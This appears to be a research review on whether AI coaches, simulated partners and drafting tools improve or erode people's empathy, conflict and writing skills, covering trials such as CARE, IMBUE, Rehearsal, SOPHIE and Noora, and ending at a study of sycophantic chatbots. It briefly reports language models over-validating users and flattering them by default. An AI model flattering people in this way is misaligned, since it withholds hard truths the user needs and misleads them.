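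The people without feedback also kept looking for solutions. One explained, "I do not want to leave them with nothing". In the last conversation, 48% of this group thought they had used suggestions well, compared with 14% of the feedback group.

In an earlier trial, *IMBUE* (Lin, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), 86 participants brought two difficult conversations from their own lives. In the paper's example, someone wants their father to accept a carer because he forgets his medicine. Their first draft says he "constantly" forgets. After feedback requesting a number, the writer changes this to four times in two weeks and adds that they are worried.

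IMBUE teaches skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a form of psychotherapy. These include describing the facts without judgement, saying how one feels and asking clearly for what one wants. After one training session, skill ratings rose by 17.6% among people who received feedback and by 0.1% among those who only practised with a simulated partner.

All three trials therefore favour feedback. But feedback both helps people see what is wrong with their messages and shows them what the researchers are measuring. A person in a control group might comfort friends well but not know that paraphrasing earns points.

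The Lend an Ear videos help to separate the two because they gave general instruction without commenting on anyone's messages. They produced a little over half of the coach's gain. The comparison is imperfect because one video recommended expressions of support such as "I'm here to talk", which the six scores don't directly reward. A fairer test would give the control group written scoring rules to practise with.

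### Confidence and skill

Confidence rose slightly in both CARE groups, with no significant difference between them. Among people who practised without feedback, confidence in listening and asking questions rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7, even as their messages became less empathic. They went from underestimating their rank among participants on these skills by about 12 percentile points before practising to overestimating it by about 6 afterwards.

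In IMBUE, practice alone raised people's confidence about the conversation they had rehearsed by 17% and reduced their fear by 25%, but barely changed their skill. Practice with feedback raised confidence by 44% and reduced fear by 41%.

Someone who apologises well but dreads doing it may need only more confidence. More confidence could harm someone whose apology is mostly excuses, since they would deliver it with more conviction.

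Feedback can also lower confidence. One CARE participant, who received criticism on six of seven messages, felt that nothing would ever satisfy the AI and worried about becoming a "generic text counselor". Graduate students who later used CARE in a psychotherapy course seem to have responded better to the feedback. According to *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), they rated their learning at 5.90 out of 7 when they received feedback and reflected on individual replies, compared with 4.61 when they only reflected on the session as a whole. They also argued about whether the AI's suggestions were any better than what they had written. The learning ratings are closer to a measure of confidence than of skill, because a student can find a session useful without learning much from it.

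The largest recent study of medical students has the same problem. In *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot*, Müller, Lemberg and colleagues (2026) studied 162 students at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. Each student had one conversation with a simulated patient and then received AI feedback. In one scenario, the student had to tell a heavy smoker that he had lung cancer. Students' average rating of how prepared they felt rose from 5.89 to 6.83 out of 10.

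The study was quasi-experimental. Students' year of study, not random assignment, determined which patient they talked to, and there was no comparison group without the chatbot. Students might have felt just as prepared after reading about the subject for 22 minutes, the typical length of a conversation. Another 39 students talked to the chatbot but never gave a second rating.

The feedback did little to distinguish good conversations from bad ones, since 92 of the 162 students received the same grade, 85%. There was no detectable relationship between how useful students found the feedback and how much more prepared they felt. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that self-ratings may overstate the gains, and recommend randomised studies in which experienced teachers assess the students. Despite the paper's title, the evidence so far is about how prepared students felt, not their skill.

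### New situations

Lin and colleagues tested whether practice in one situation improves how people handle another. Participants trained on the easier of their two situations, then attempted the harder one without feedback. Those who had received feedback in training did about as well in the harder situation as they had just done in the easier one, and better than they had done before training.

Confidence and fear, however, didn't improve significantly for the new situation. People may therefore learn a general way of wording things but become less nervous only about the conversation they practiced. If so, they would need to rehearse again before each difficult call, even after learning what to say.

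The evidence that skill carried over to a second situation is fairly weak. Participants' improvement over their first attempt was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Nobody had attempted the second situation before training, so the researchers had to compare performance in two different conversations. Some participants might have handled the second one well without training.

Lend an Ear provides some evidence that practice carries over to new problems, because its participants improved even though they faced a different problem each time. However, all the problems were ones that a colleague or acquaintance might share. Kumar and colleagues note that comforting a spouse or close friend may involve shared memories and plans, which a simulated stranger can't offer. They think the underlying skill is the same, but they didn't test this.

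### AI judges and the behaviours they score

In each of the three randomised trials, the coaching and scoring relied on the same model or the same training data. GPT-4o did both in Lend an Ear, and IMBUE's feedback model also rated people's skill. CARE used separate models to score the messages, but the researchers trained them on the same set of expert comments as the coach. The scoring could therefore share the coach's biases, and participants could appear to improve just by adopting them.

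The researchers' main defence is that AI judges agree with experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 200 conversations by three experts, several language models and a large number of ordinary people. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the AI and the experts. Ordinary people were less reliable.

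The AI's figure is slightly inflated because the researchers compared its ratings with the middle rating of the three experts, which is steadier than any single expert's. The experts' own figure comes from comparing individuals. Even so, the AI was clearly applying the rules in much the same way as the experts.

Agreement between experts also varied by behaviour. It was 0.69 on whether someone gave unsolicited advice or encouraged their partner to say more, both of which are easy to spot in a text, but only 0.43 on whether someone showed understanding. The finding that just 9% of conversations in Lend an Ear showed understanding effectively therefore depends on one of the less certain scores.

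The GPT-4o judge in Lend an Ear doesn't seem to have simply favoured its own style. When the researchers had four language models play the supporter, GPT-4o's replies scored lowest, partly because they contained more advice, so the model apparently didn't follow the lessons it gave as the coach.

Agreement with experts shows that an AI can apply a set of rules, but those rules may not capture what a particular person needs. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Matthew Groh, who worked on both Lend an Ear and the comparison with experts, warns that language models can validate too much, such as by telling someone "You did everything right" instead of a hard truth. A score that rises with validation could encourage the same fault in people. This matters more when a friend wants to know whether they were partly to blame for a quarrel than when someone's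 father has died.

### Simulated partners and short delays

Language models tend to be agreeable, which makes them poor partners for practising difficult conversations. The CARE team gave its simulated patients rules such as being sceptical about help at first and not revealing too much early on. According to Stanford HAI, the system checks each reply against the rules and rewrites any that break them. About 95% of the counsellors rated the patients as authentic.

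A more experienced participant wasn't persuaded, noticing that the simulated patient politely refused every suggestion, when most real people would say it was a good idea "just to get you to shut up". A friend might accept a poor apology to end an awkward conversation, then gradually stop calling. A simulated friend could be programmed to do the same, but the person rehearsing would have no reason to care that the calls had stopped.

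None of these trials tested skill later than the training session. Louie and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both say their results don't establish lasting improvement. People can also do better on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to learning. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) found higher scores in a second conversation with SOPHIE, a simulated patient for practising talks about serious illness. The paper notes that, without a comparison group, the higher scores might be due to familiarity with the interface or an easier scenario.

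*Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of SOPHIE, a virtual patient. Longer studies are also feasible. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that randomly assigned medical students to train with an AI simulator or in the conventional way, and followed their skills over an academic year.

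The delay may not matter much for some purposes. Lin and colleagues point out that people can use a system like IMBUE just before a conversation they dread. Someone about to call the friend they left waiting at dinner needs the benefit to last only an hour, though it must still carry over from a simulated friend to the real one.

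## Trials that test practised skills on real people

Rehearsing with a simulated partner is useful only if it helps with real people, who are harder to deal with. A friend who has been kept waiting for an hour, for example, wants something from the apology, perhaps an explanation or a promise, and may take offence at a phrase that a simulated friend accepted. The real friend also remembers past disappointments and reacts with face and voice during the apology.

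Several trials have had people practise with AI and then talk to a human, usually a researcher, an actor or a clinician, instead of scoring them inside the simulation. These conversations are a harder test than talking to a chatbot, but an easier one than talking to a friend who is upset.

### Interests, rights and power

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration. It presents a system of the same name that teaches the interests-rights-power scheme for classifying what people say in a conflict.

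Someone who appeals to interests talks about what either side wants, needs or fears. The friend might say, "I was worried about you. What happened?" Someone who appeals to rights invokes a rule or standard, as in "You promised, and people should keep their promises." Someone who uses power threatens or attacks, as in "Do that again and I'll stop inviting you." According to the theory, people tend to answer power with power, so the quarrel escalates, whereas talking about interests gives them a problem they can solve together. The full scheme has eight strategies. Interests, proposals and concessions count as cooperative, while rights and power count as competitive.

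In Rehearsal, the language model GPT-4 chooses the simulated character's next strategy before writing a line to match it. It also scores how close the conflict is to a resolution, so the character gives way only after several cooperative messages. Without these steps, the character gave in too quickly. Users can see alternatives to their own message and how the character might respond to each.

### A quarrel with a researcher

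Shaikh and colleagues recruited 40 people online. All of them could watch a four-minute lecture on the strategies and read a summary, and half, chosen at random, could also practise three conflicts in Rehearsal. Training lasted 25 minutes at most. Everyone then had a new conflict by text chat, without help, with someone they knew was a real person. That person was one of the researchers and didn't know who had practised.

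Each side sent ten messages. The table shows how often participants used four of the strategies, on average.

| Strategy | Lecture only | Lecture and Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposals | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Power | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Rights | 0.5 | about 0 |

People who had practised used the two main cooperative strategies about twice as often as those who had not, and Shaikh and colleagues put the average reduction in competitive strategies between the groups at 67%. Nobody had a conflict with the confederate before training, so the study can't show how much any individual changed.

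With 20 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 3.6 fewer uses of power per conversation, so the true reduction could be very small or nearly total. For interests, the interval is about 0.7 to 2.3 more uses. The researchers tested eight strategies, which raised the chance of a false positive. The increases in interests and proposals would still be statistically significant after a strict correction for this, but the reductions in power and rights would not. The sample is large enough to conclude that practice made people more cooperative in this test, but too small to make the 67% figure reliable.

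The test was also easier than a real quarrel because the confederate behaved much like the software, opening with a competitive message, retaliating against threats and giving way after repeated cooperation. Participants who had learned how the simulation worked could have anticipated these responses. Real friends may stay angry however well someone phrases things. The researchers counted strategies but didn't ask whether the other person felt better about the dispute.

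Practice did not significantly improve people's scores on a quiz about the strategies. People can also learn a strategy in training and still be unwilling to use it. Two people in the Rehearsal group did fairly well on the quiz but appealed to interests only once in the conflict. One of them explained that they were "stubborn by nature" and did not want a rude person to win.

After the quarrel, both groups rated themselves as less cooperative than they had before training. In trials that ended after practice with a simulated partner, participants' confidence tended to rise. The Rehearsal group also rated themselves as more forceful than the lecture group rated themselves, although the Rehearsal group had made fewer threats. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that practice had made people better at noticing their own threats.

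### Patients played by actors

Medical schools have long used actors to play patients, which makes it easier to test people face to face. Haut and colleagues randomly assigned 51 students and clinicians to spend 30 minutes either with SOPHIE or reading about the same skills. SOPHIE appeared on a video call as a 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer and gave feedback after each of three exercises. Before and after training, every participant had a video call with an actor playing a cancer patient. That actor scored the conversation. Four other actors also scored it from a recording, without knowing who had trained with SOPHIE or which conversation came first.

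On a scale from 0 to 1, the SOPHIE group's overall score rose from 0.52 to 0.67, while the reading group's rose from 0.59 to 0.65, a statistically significant difference in improvement. This is better evidence of transfer than a score from the coaching AI, because human judges assessed how participants treated another person.

The two groups nevertheless finished with almost the same scores. By chance, the SOPHIE group had started lower, and people who score unusually low on one test tend to score higher on the next even without training. This may explain some of SOPHIE's apparent advantage. Each participant also took both tests on the same day, so the trial doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

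Wang and colleagues tested a longer period of practice and found no clear benefit. They assigned 50 British medical students by coin toss to either their normal course alone or the same course plus SimPatient, a chatbot that plays patients. The SimPatient group was supposed to complete at least ten sessions of 20 minutes or more over three months. Trained examiners then scored all the students' communication in a practical exam.

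Scores rose by 11 points in the SimPatient group and 6 points in the other group. The estimated difference was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −13.6 to 22.4. Students' scores had a standard deviation of about 22 points, and the trial was too small to distinguish between a large benefit, no effect and moderate harm from this kind of practice.

If the true effect is small, the chatbot's design may be one reason. Wang and colleagues say that SimPatient rarely gave students emotional cues to respond to and rarely changed the course of a consultation. Only later versions assessed students against standard consultation frameworks, and other trials suggest that practice without good feedback achieves little.

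Comparisons with human role play have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 trial of 56 students by Z. Wang, Fan and colleagues, in which those who practised with simulated patients did better in a practical exam than those who practised by conventional role play. *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI patient with actors. According to Wang and colleagues, the 378 students thought they had improved with both, but rated their skills higher after training with the actors.

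### Negotiation, social anxiety and management

Outside medicine, most recent studies measure how people feel about a difficult conversation, not how they handle it. In the largest of them, *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), AI practice did worse than a negotiation handbook. People used ChatGPT, the handbook or Trucey to prepare to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off. Trucey is an AI tool that combined the handbook's content with personal advice and a simulated negotiation.

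*AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) reports that, among 267 participants, Trucey reduced fear slightly more than ChatGPT did. But participants found the handbook more empowering and easier to use than either AI tool. In interviews, they said they wanted an overview before specific guidance, while Trucey gave them advice one turn at a time. The outcomes were participants' own ratings, so Trucey's users might still have negotiated better than the handbook's readers. The experiment shows why a trial should compare AI with good written advice as well as with no help.

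Feeling calmer is a worthwhile result in itself for people with social anxiety, because fear can stop them from starting a conversation. *Investigating “Another Me” digital twin technology* reports an exploratory randomised study of 32 people with social anxiety who were about to talk face to face with a stranger. Watching a simulation of themselves beforehand may have reduced their anxiety and physical tension. The paper attributes this to the whole procedure and doesn't claim that the digital double was responsible. Wang and Hong (2026), in *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*, had 19 people try a tool that writes scenes for them to imagine, to help them face their fears. The study tested whether the tool was practical, not whether users later coped better with people.

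Research on managers is at a similar stage. *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* reports interviews in which managers valued low-risk practice for difficult conversations. Smith (2026) notes in *Employers Role-Play Terminations with AI Training Simulators* that employers can already use AI to rehearse dismissing someone.

### Four weeks of practice with Noora

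Noora, a chatbot from Stanford University, has users repeatedly practise one narrow skill, replying supportively to what someone says. It makes a statement such as "My current job is too stressful", asks whether it is positive, neutral or negative, and then asks for a reply. GPT-4 grades the reply and explains the grade. Noora shows confetti if the reply is supportive, or a better example written by the researchers if it isn't.

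*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, by Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of Noora. The 30 participants were between 11 and 35 years old, and all had responded supportively no more than 60% of the time in a first conversation. Half used Noora and half went on a waiting list. The researchers asked the Noora group to answer ten statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Most answered more than the expected 200, though one person stopped after 55.

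Before and after those four weeks, each participant had a 20-minute video call with a specialist in autism or special education. During ordinary conversation, the specialist mentioned at least three pieces of bad news and two of good news. The researchers scored each response as empathetic or not. For example, "Bummer" counted as an empathetic response to "I had the worst day today", but "Everyone has bad days" did not. In all but two of the second calls, the specialist didn't know whether the participant had used Noora. Another specialist, who also didn't know which participants had used it, rescored a third of the recordings and agreed with 88% of the scores.

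The Noora group's average rose from 17% to 51%, while the waiting-list group's rose from 29% to 31%. In a conversation with five such statements, the Noora group would go from about one suitable response to two or three. Like the SOPHIE group, the Noora group started lower, but it finished well ahead, so catching up is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Participants had correctly judged whether Noora's statements were positive or negative 93% of the time. Like many of the people Kumar and colleagues studied, they seem to have found it easier to recognise the feeling than to put it into words.

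Because of a technical fault, the first ten people assigned to Noora saw some statements that didn't call for empathy, so the researchers removed those people and recruited ten others. Two thirds of the final Noora group were therefore replacements, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were comparable. People on the waiting list received no training, so a handbook or a human coach might have worked just as well. Koegel, a partner in an autism consultancy, and her colleagues tested people at the end of the four weeks but did not follow them up later. They offered another four weeks with Noora to a few people who had improved little, and all of them made further gains, but there was no comparison group.

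Dolan (2026) describes a second study in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*. Three autistic interns at a hospital, aged 19 to 22, used Noora before or after their shifts three days a week. To test them in the workplace, job coaches started brief conversations with them, mentioned things such as a mistake at work, and recorded their replies. One intern's rate of empathetic responses rose from about 50% to between 75% and 100%. Another started at about 29% and also reached high scores. The third reached 90% after the researchers let him answer by voice.

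The researchers started each intern's training at a different time, so if each intern improves soon after starting, an outside event is a less likely explanation. But three people are too few to show how often Noora works, and job coaches are likely to be more patient than other colleagues. A larger trial, registered as *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism*, may help. Its estimated enrolment is 540.

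### Better communication or conformity

Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) presented the trial as a success. *Noora*, a blog post by Autism Answers Back, objects that this headline treats autistic people as lacking empathy and in need of repair. It cites the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other and neither side alone is at fault. On this view, Noora teaches autistic people to mimic the replies other people expect, while those people learn nothing about them.

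The post acknowledges that scores rose, but notes that the trial didn't measure whether participants enjoyed conversations more, felt less lonely or were better understood. It suggests a version of Noora that offers model answers by autistic people and also trains non-autistic users. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to teach non-autistic people about autistic communication.

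Koegel and colleagues reply that many autistic people want this kind of help. Of the 53 people they recruited, 51 said they wanted to improve their socialising. Autistic testers helped shape the program, which accepted many different answers. After the trial, 11 of the 15 users agreed that the skills fitted their conversations and that they could use them regularly, while two disagreed.

These answers are good evidence that participants chose the training and that most liked it. They don't settle whether it improved communication, because someone may want to learn the expected replies mainly to avoid being penalised at work. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, found a similar tension between what autistic workers wanted from AI advice and what a practitioner thought was good for them.

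Noora's grading also gives the critics some support. When a user answered a statement about stress with "Sorry to hear that. Me too", Noora marked it wrong for shifting attention to the user, although human raters thought it was fine. Many people show sympathy by sharing a similar experience. The raters agreed with 85% of Noora's verdicts, but cases like this show how a program can turn one conversational style into a rule.

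A trial could test the critics' claim by asking both people after each conversation whether they felt understood and how tiring it was. If Noora's users gave more supportive replies but found conversations more exhausting, the training would have mainly helped the people they talked to.

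## Experiments that take the AI away

The simplest way to find out whether people can still write an apology alone after a year of sending AI-drafted ones is to take the AI away. In a withdrawal experiment, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI, then have everyone do a similar task unaided.

A lower score in the AI group can reflect slower learning rather than a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 75 people solved logic puzzles alone, practised with no AI, expensive AI help or cheap AI help, then worked alone again. They began by placing about 2 objects correctly per minute. This rate rose by 1.95 for those who practised without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help, and 1.32 for those with cheap help. The gap between the first and last groups is weak evidence, since chance could fairly easily produce it. Even if the gap is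 real, the people with cheap help still improved, only more slowly. Without the first test, their slower learning would have looked like a decline in skill.

The comparison group also has to avoid AI, which has become hard to ensure. In a pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment on programmers, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens. An experiment on private messages would face the same problem, and participants would presumably be less willing to share their screens.

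### Support messages and customer chats

No published experiment appears to have used this design for personal messages, empathy or conflict, for example by having people write an apology or condolence note themselves after letting AI draft earlier ones. The rehearsal trials tested people after the coaching stopped, but the AI in those trials helped people prepare for a conversation rather than writing their side of it.

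A few studies come close to testing people without the AI. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI's effects on well-being and relationships, describes a randomised trial in which people received AI suggestions while replying to someone who wanted emotional support. They expressed more empathy than a control group, especially those who had struggled at first, and there was no sign that they relied on the tool too much. But they could see the suggestions as they replied, so the trial doesn't show how they would have replied alone.

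Shen and Tamkin also cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues on everyday writing, including performance reviews and welcoming emails. AI improved what people wrote, but the improvement disappeared when they did later tasks without it. These tasks do involve writing to other people, although welcoming emails rarely involve conflict.

In the study with the longest exposure to AI, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied support agents at a software firm who answered customers by text chat. An AI tool suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Technical faults sometimes made the tool unavailable for anything from a few minutes to a few hours.

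When the tool failed a month after an agent started using it, the agent handled chats hardly any faster than before having AI. After three months, agents were faster during outages than they had been before they had AI. The improvement came from agents who had followed many of the suggestions from the start, while those who had mostly ignored them showed none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying unfamiliar ways of writing, such as showing more empathy or pausing to recap, and seeing how customers responded.

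That is an encouraging account of how AI suggestions could teach people to deal with one another, but the evidence for it is rough because the outages weren't random and the estimates are noisy. Agents seemed to save more time during outages (15% to 25%) than when the tool was working (10% to 15%), which suggests that the chats during outages differed in kind. The study also measured how long chats lasted during outages, not how well agents treated customers. A friend who has been let down may feel brushed off by the kind of quick answer that a customer with a payroll problem would probably welcome.

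### Cover letters

The best evidence that people can learn from AI writing comes from research on job applications. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, had 2,238 people spend two minutes improving a badly written cover letter, then gave them a short lesson on five principles of professional writing. One group then practiced by rewriting another letter with an AI tool, a second group rewrote it alone, and a third did not practice. The tool instantly revised the letter to follow the five principles, and the participant could then edit the result.

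Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled and a reward for doing well. GPT-4o scored each letter from 0 to 10 on each principle.

| Principle | Practised alone | Practised with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use fewer words and ideas | 3.84 | 4.12 | 0.28 |
| Make reading easy | 6.03 | 6.21 | 0.18 |
| Make the text easy to navigate | 5.56 | 6.17 | 0.61 |
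| Use enough formatting, but no more | 2.76 | 3.86 | 1.10 |
| Make it easy to respond | 4.45 | 4.66 | 0.21 |
| Average | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |

People who had practised with AI wrote better letters, by 0.38 standard deviations, even though they reported working less hard during practice. The advantage was just as large the next day, when 87% of the participants came back for another unaided test. People who had practised alone did hardly any better than people who hadn't practised at all. A separate group of 150 people was asked to predict the results, and most expected people to learn more from practising alone than from practising with AI.

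Nearly three quarters of the gain came from navigation and formatting, such as headings and bold type. The improvement had only a small effect on human readers. When they chose between pairs of letters as if they were hiring, they picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50% of the time.

A further experiment with 2,003 people helps explain the gain. Some read an AI-revised letter that they couldn't edit. They improved as much as people who practised with the tool, and took over two minutes less. The benefit therefore seems to come from seeing a good example. The lesson had told everyone to make key information easy to find, and the revised letter showed them how to do it.

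Lira and colleagues also compared the tool with 49 professional editors, who had an average of 25 years of experience and sent each participant comments and a rewritten letter. On the later unaided test, the AI group scored slightly higher than the editors' group, but readers were equally likely to choose letters from either group for an interview. The scores measured how well letters followed the five principles, which the AI's rewrites had followed more closely than the editors' did, so the AI group's small advantage may be weak evidence of better writing in general.

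### Fractions and reading comprehension

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports the opposite result. In three experiments with a total of 1,222 people, some participants worked with the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fractions experiments, the researchers gave the model each problem and its solution in advance, so participants could get the right answer by typing "answer?". After at most 10 to 15 minutes, the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, with no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer.

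| Unaided problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, a test that people with AI could pass without knowing any fractions, so they kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the other. In the second experiment, they screened people before anyone had AI and also gave the comparison group a sidebar that later disappeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In the reading experiment, where people were also screened beforehand,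 there were clear differences in both measures.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the later problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the people who asked for hints may have been keener to learn, although the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

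Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so that working alone feels slow. People who rarely work alone may also not find out what they are capable of. Another possibility is that they were annoyed, since they had just lost a useful tool without warning, and their pay didn't depend on getting the remaining problems right. Annoyance might wear off within the hour, but the test came immediately, so the experiments can't distinguish annoyance from a lasting change.

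### An unfamiliar programming library

To study how people learn at work, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several jobs at once. None had used it before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which was probably how they learned. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

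From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
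| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The AI wrote the code in both the first and last rows, but the people in the last row then asked questions until they understood it, which took about four and a half minutes longer. This comparison is little more than an anecdote, because one row has two people and the other has four. Better programmers may also ask better questions.

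The 12 people in the bottom three rows did about as well as the programmers without AI. Thoughtful use seems to have protected their learning without adding much to it. *Designing Against Deskilling* found a similar result when people received feedback on how they were using AI.

### Why the results differ

A finished cover letter shows the techniques used to write it, so a reader can copy them. But seeing that 5/6 − 1/3 = 1/2 doesn't show anyone how to find a common denominator. Lira and colleagues make this point, and doubt that examples would work as well in mathematics or programming. Code falls somewhere in between, because a programmer can learn a lot by studying it but can also run it without reading it.

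The experiments on fractions and programming suggest that people need to work through what the AI gives them to learn from it. With cover letters, however, people who only read an example learned as much as people who edited one, but they had just had a lesson on what to look for. Someone who asks a chatbot for an apology and sends it after a glance has had no such lesson.

The studies also differed widely in how well people could learn without AI, which may matter as much as anything the AI did. In the fractions experiments, anyone who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution. Programmers could see when their code failed. People who rewrote a cover letter alone got a single suggestion for improving it, and learned almost nothing. AI therefore replaced useful practice in the fractions and programming studies, but not in the cover letter study, where practicing alone taught people very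 little.

The timing of the tests can't explain why the results conflict, because Lira and colleagues found an advantage for the AI group both straight after practice and a day later. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin tested anyone after a delay, which makes it harder to judge how serious the harm is. Some losses do seem to last. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework still did worse afterwards.

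None of these experiments lasted long enough for an established skill to fade. The best-known evidence that such skills can fade is an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which unaided detection of adenomas declined among doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients seen before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. Scientific American also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated software, not AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

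### From cover letters to apologies

These results give some reason to expect similar effects in friendships, because interpersonal skill includes both writing and persistence. Someone replying to a friend who says "I waited an hour" has to find the words and keep trying when the first attempt sounds wrong. If ten minutes with a chatbot makes people quicker to skip a fraction problem, months of AI-drafted messages might make them quicker to give up on a difficult reply.

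Examples might also teach people to express empathy. In the trial by Louie and colleagues, counsellors who saw more strongly empathic examples in the AI's feedback tended to express more empathy in their later conversation without the feedback. This is a correlation, and examples seemed to help less with asking questions or reflecting back what a patient had said.

The gains with cover letters are hard to apply to apologies, because most of them came from layout, and headings don't suit an apology. Using fewer words and fewer ideas could even make an apology worse. A friend who has been let down twice may want to hear that the sender understands why it hurt, which "Sorry I missed dinner" leaves out.

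A stronger reason for doubt is that daily life provides unaided social practice. People who let AI draft an apology still talk to their family and disagree with colleagues, and they see at once how others react. They may get no such practice with fractions all week if AI solves those for them. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) describes how students learn to write professional messages without AI. They check whether the tone suits the relationship, look for a good example when it doesn't, and gain a little confidence when a reply arrives. Much of this can continue in other conversations even if AI drafts some of a person's messages, so the lost-practice theory would predict a smaller loss in social skill than in mathematics.

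How much this protects people depends on which conversations they hand over. If someone talks to other people 20 times a day but owes a serious apology only three times a year, letting AI draft all three removes all their practice at writing serious apologies, even though it affects a tiny fraction of their conversations. Small talk might keep them attentive and quick to respond, but it doesn't teach them to admit a fault to someone who is angry with them.

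AI may also reduce how much ordinary practice people get. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group reported 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact and slightly less loneliness. They didn't report spending less time working. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

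The effects were small and self-reported by participants who knew they had given up AI. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which could also have affected the comparison. Still, asking a neighbour for a recipe is a form of social practice, and a chatbot makes it unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues measured how much contact people had and how satisfied they were with it, not how well they handled it. They could have tested whether the extra contact improved people's skills by also asking them to settle a disagreement before and after the two weeks.

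## Studies that follow people over weeks of chatbot conversations

People also tell chatbots about their troubles without wanting help to draft a message or rehearse a conversation. Someone who missed dinner with a friend might tell a chatbot about it instead of phoning a sister. This could still affect interpersonal skill by changing how often and how willingly people practise with one another. On the phone, the person has to explain what happened, notice if the sister is losing patience, and put up with hearing that the friend has reason to be upset. The sister gets practice at listening. If the chatbot makes such calls seem tiring or unnecessary, both of them lose that practice.

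Habits like these probably change slowly, so the most useful studies follow people for weeks. RC Trust, a German research centre, describes a review by Yulu Pi and Rosco Hunter of 17 such studies of AI companions, and notes that most research on the subject looks at only a single point in time.

### Support from a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. Most compare a sycophantic AI, which the researchers instructed to support the user's views, with a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Both used GPT-4o. Because language models tend to produce flattering replies even without instructions to do so, the researchers added a second step that removed any validating language from the neutral AI's replies.

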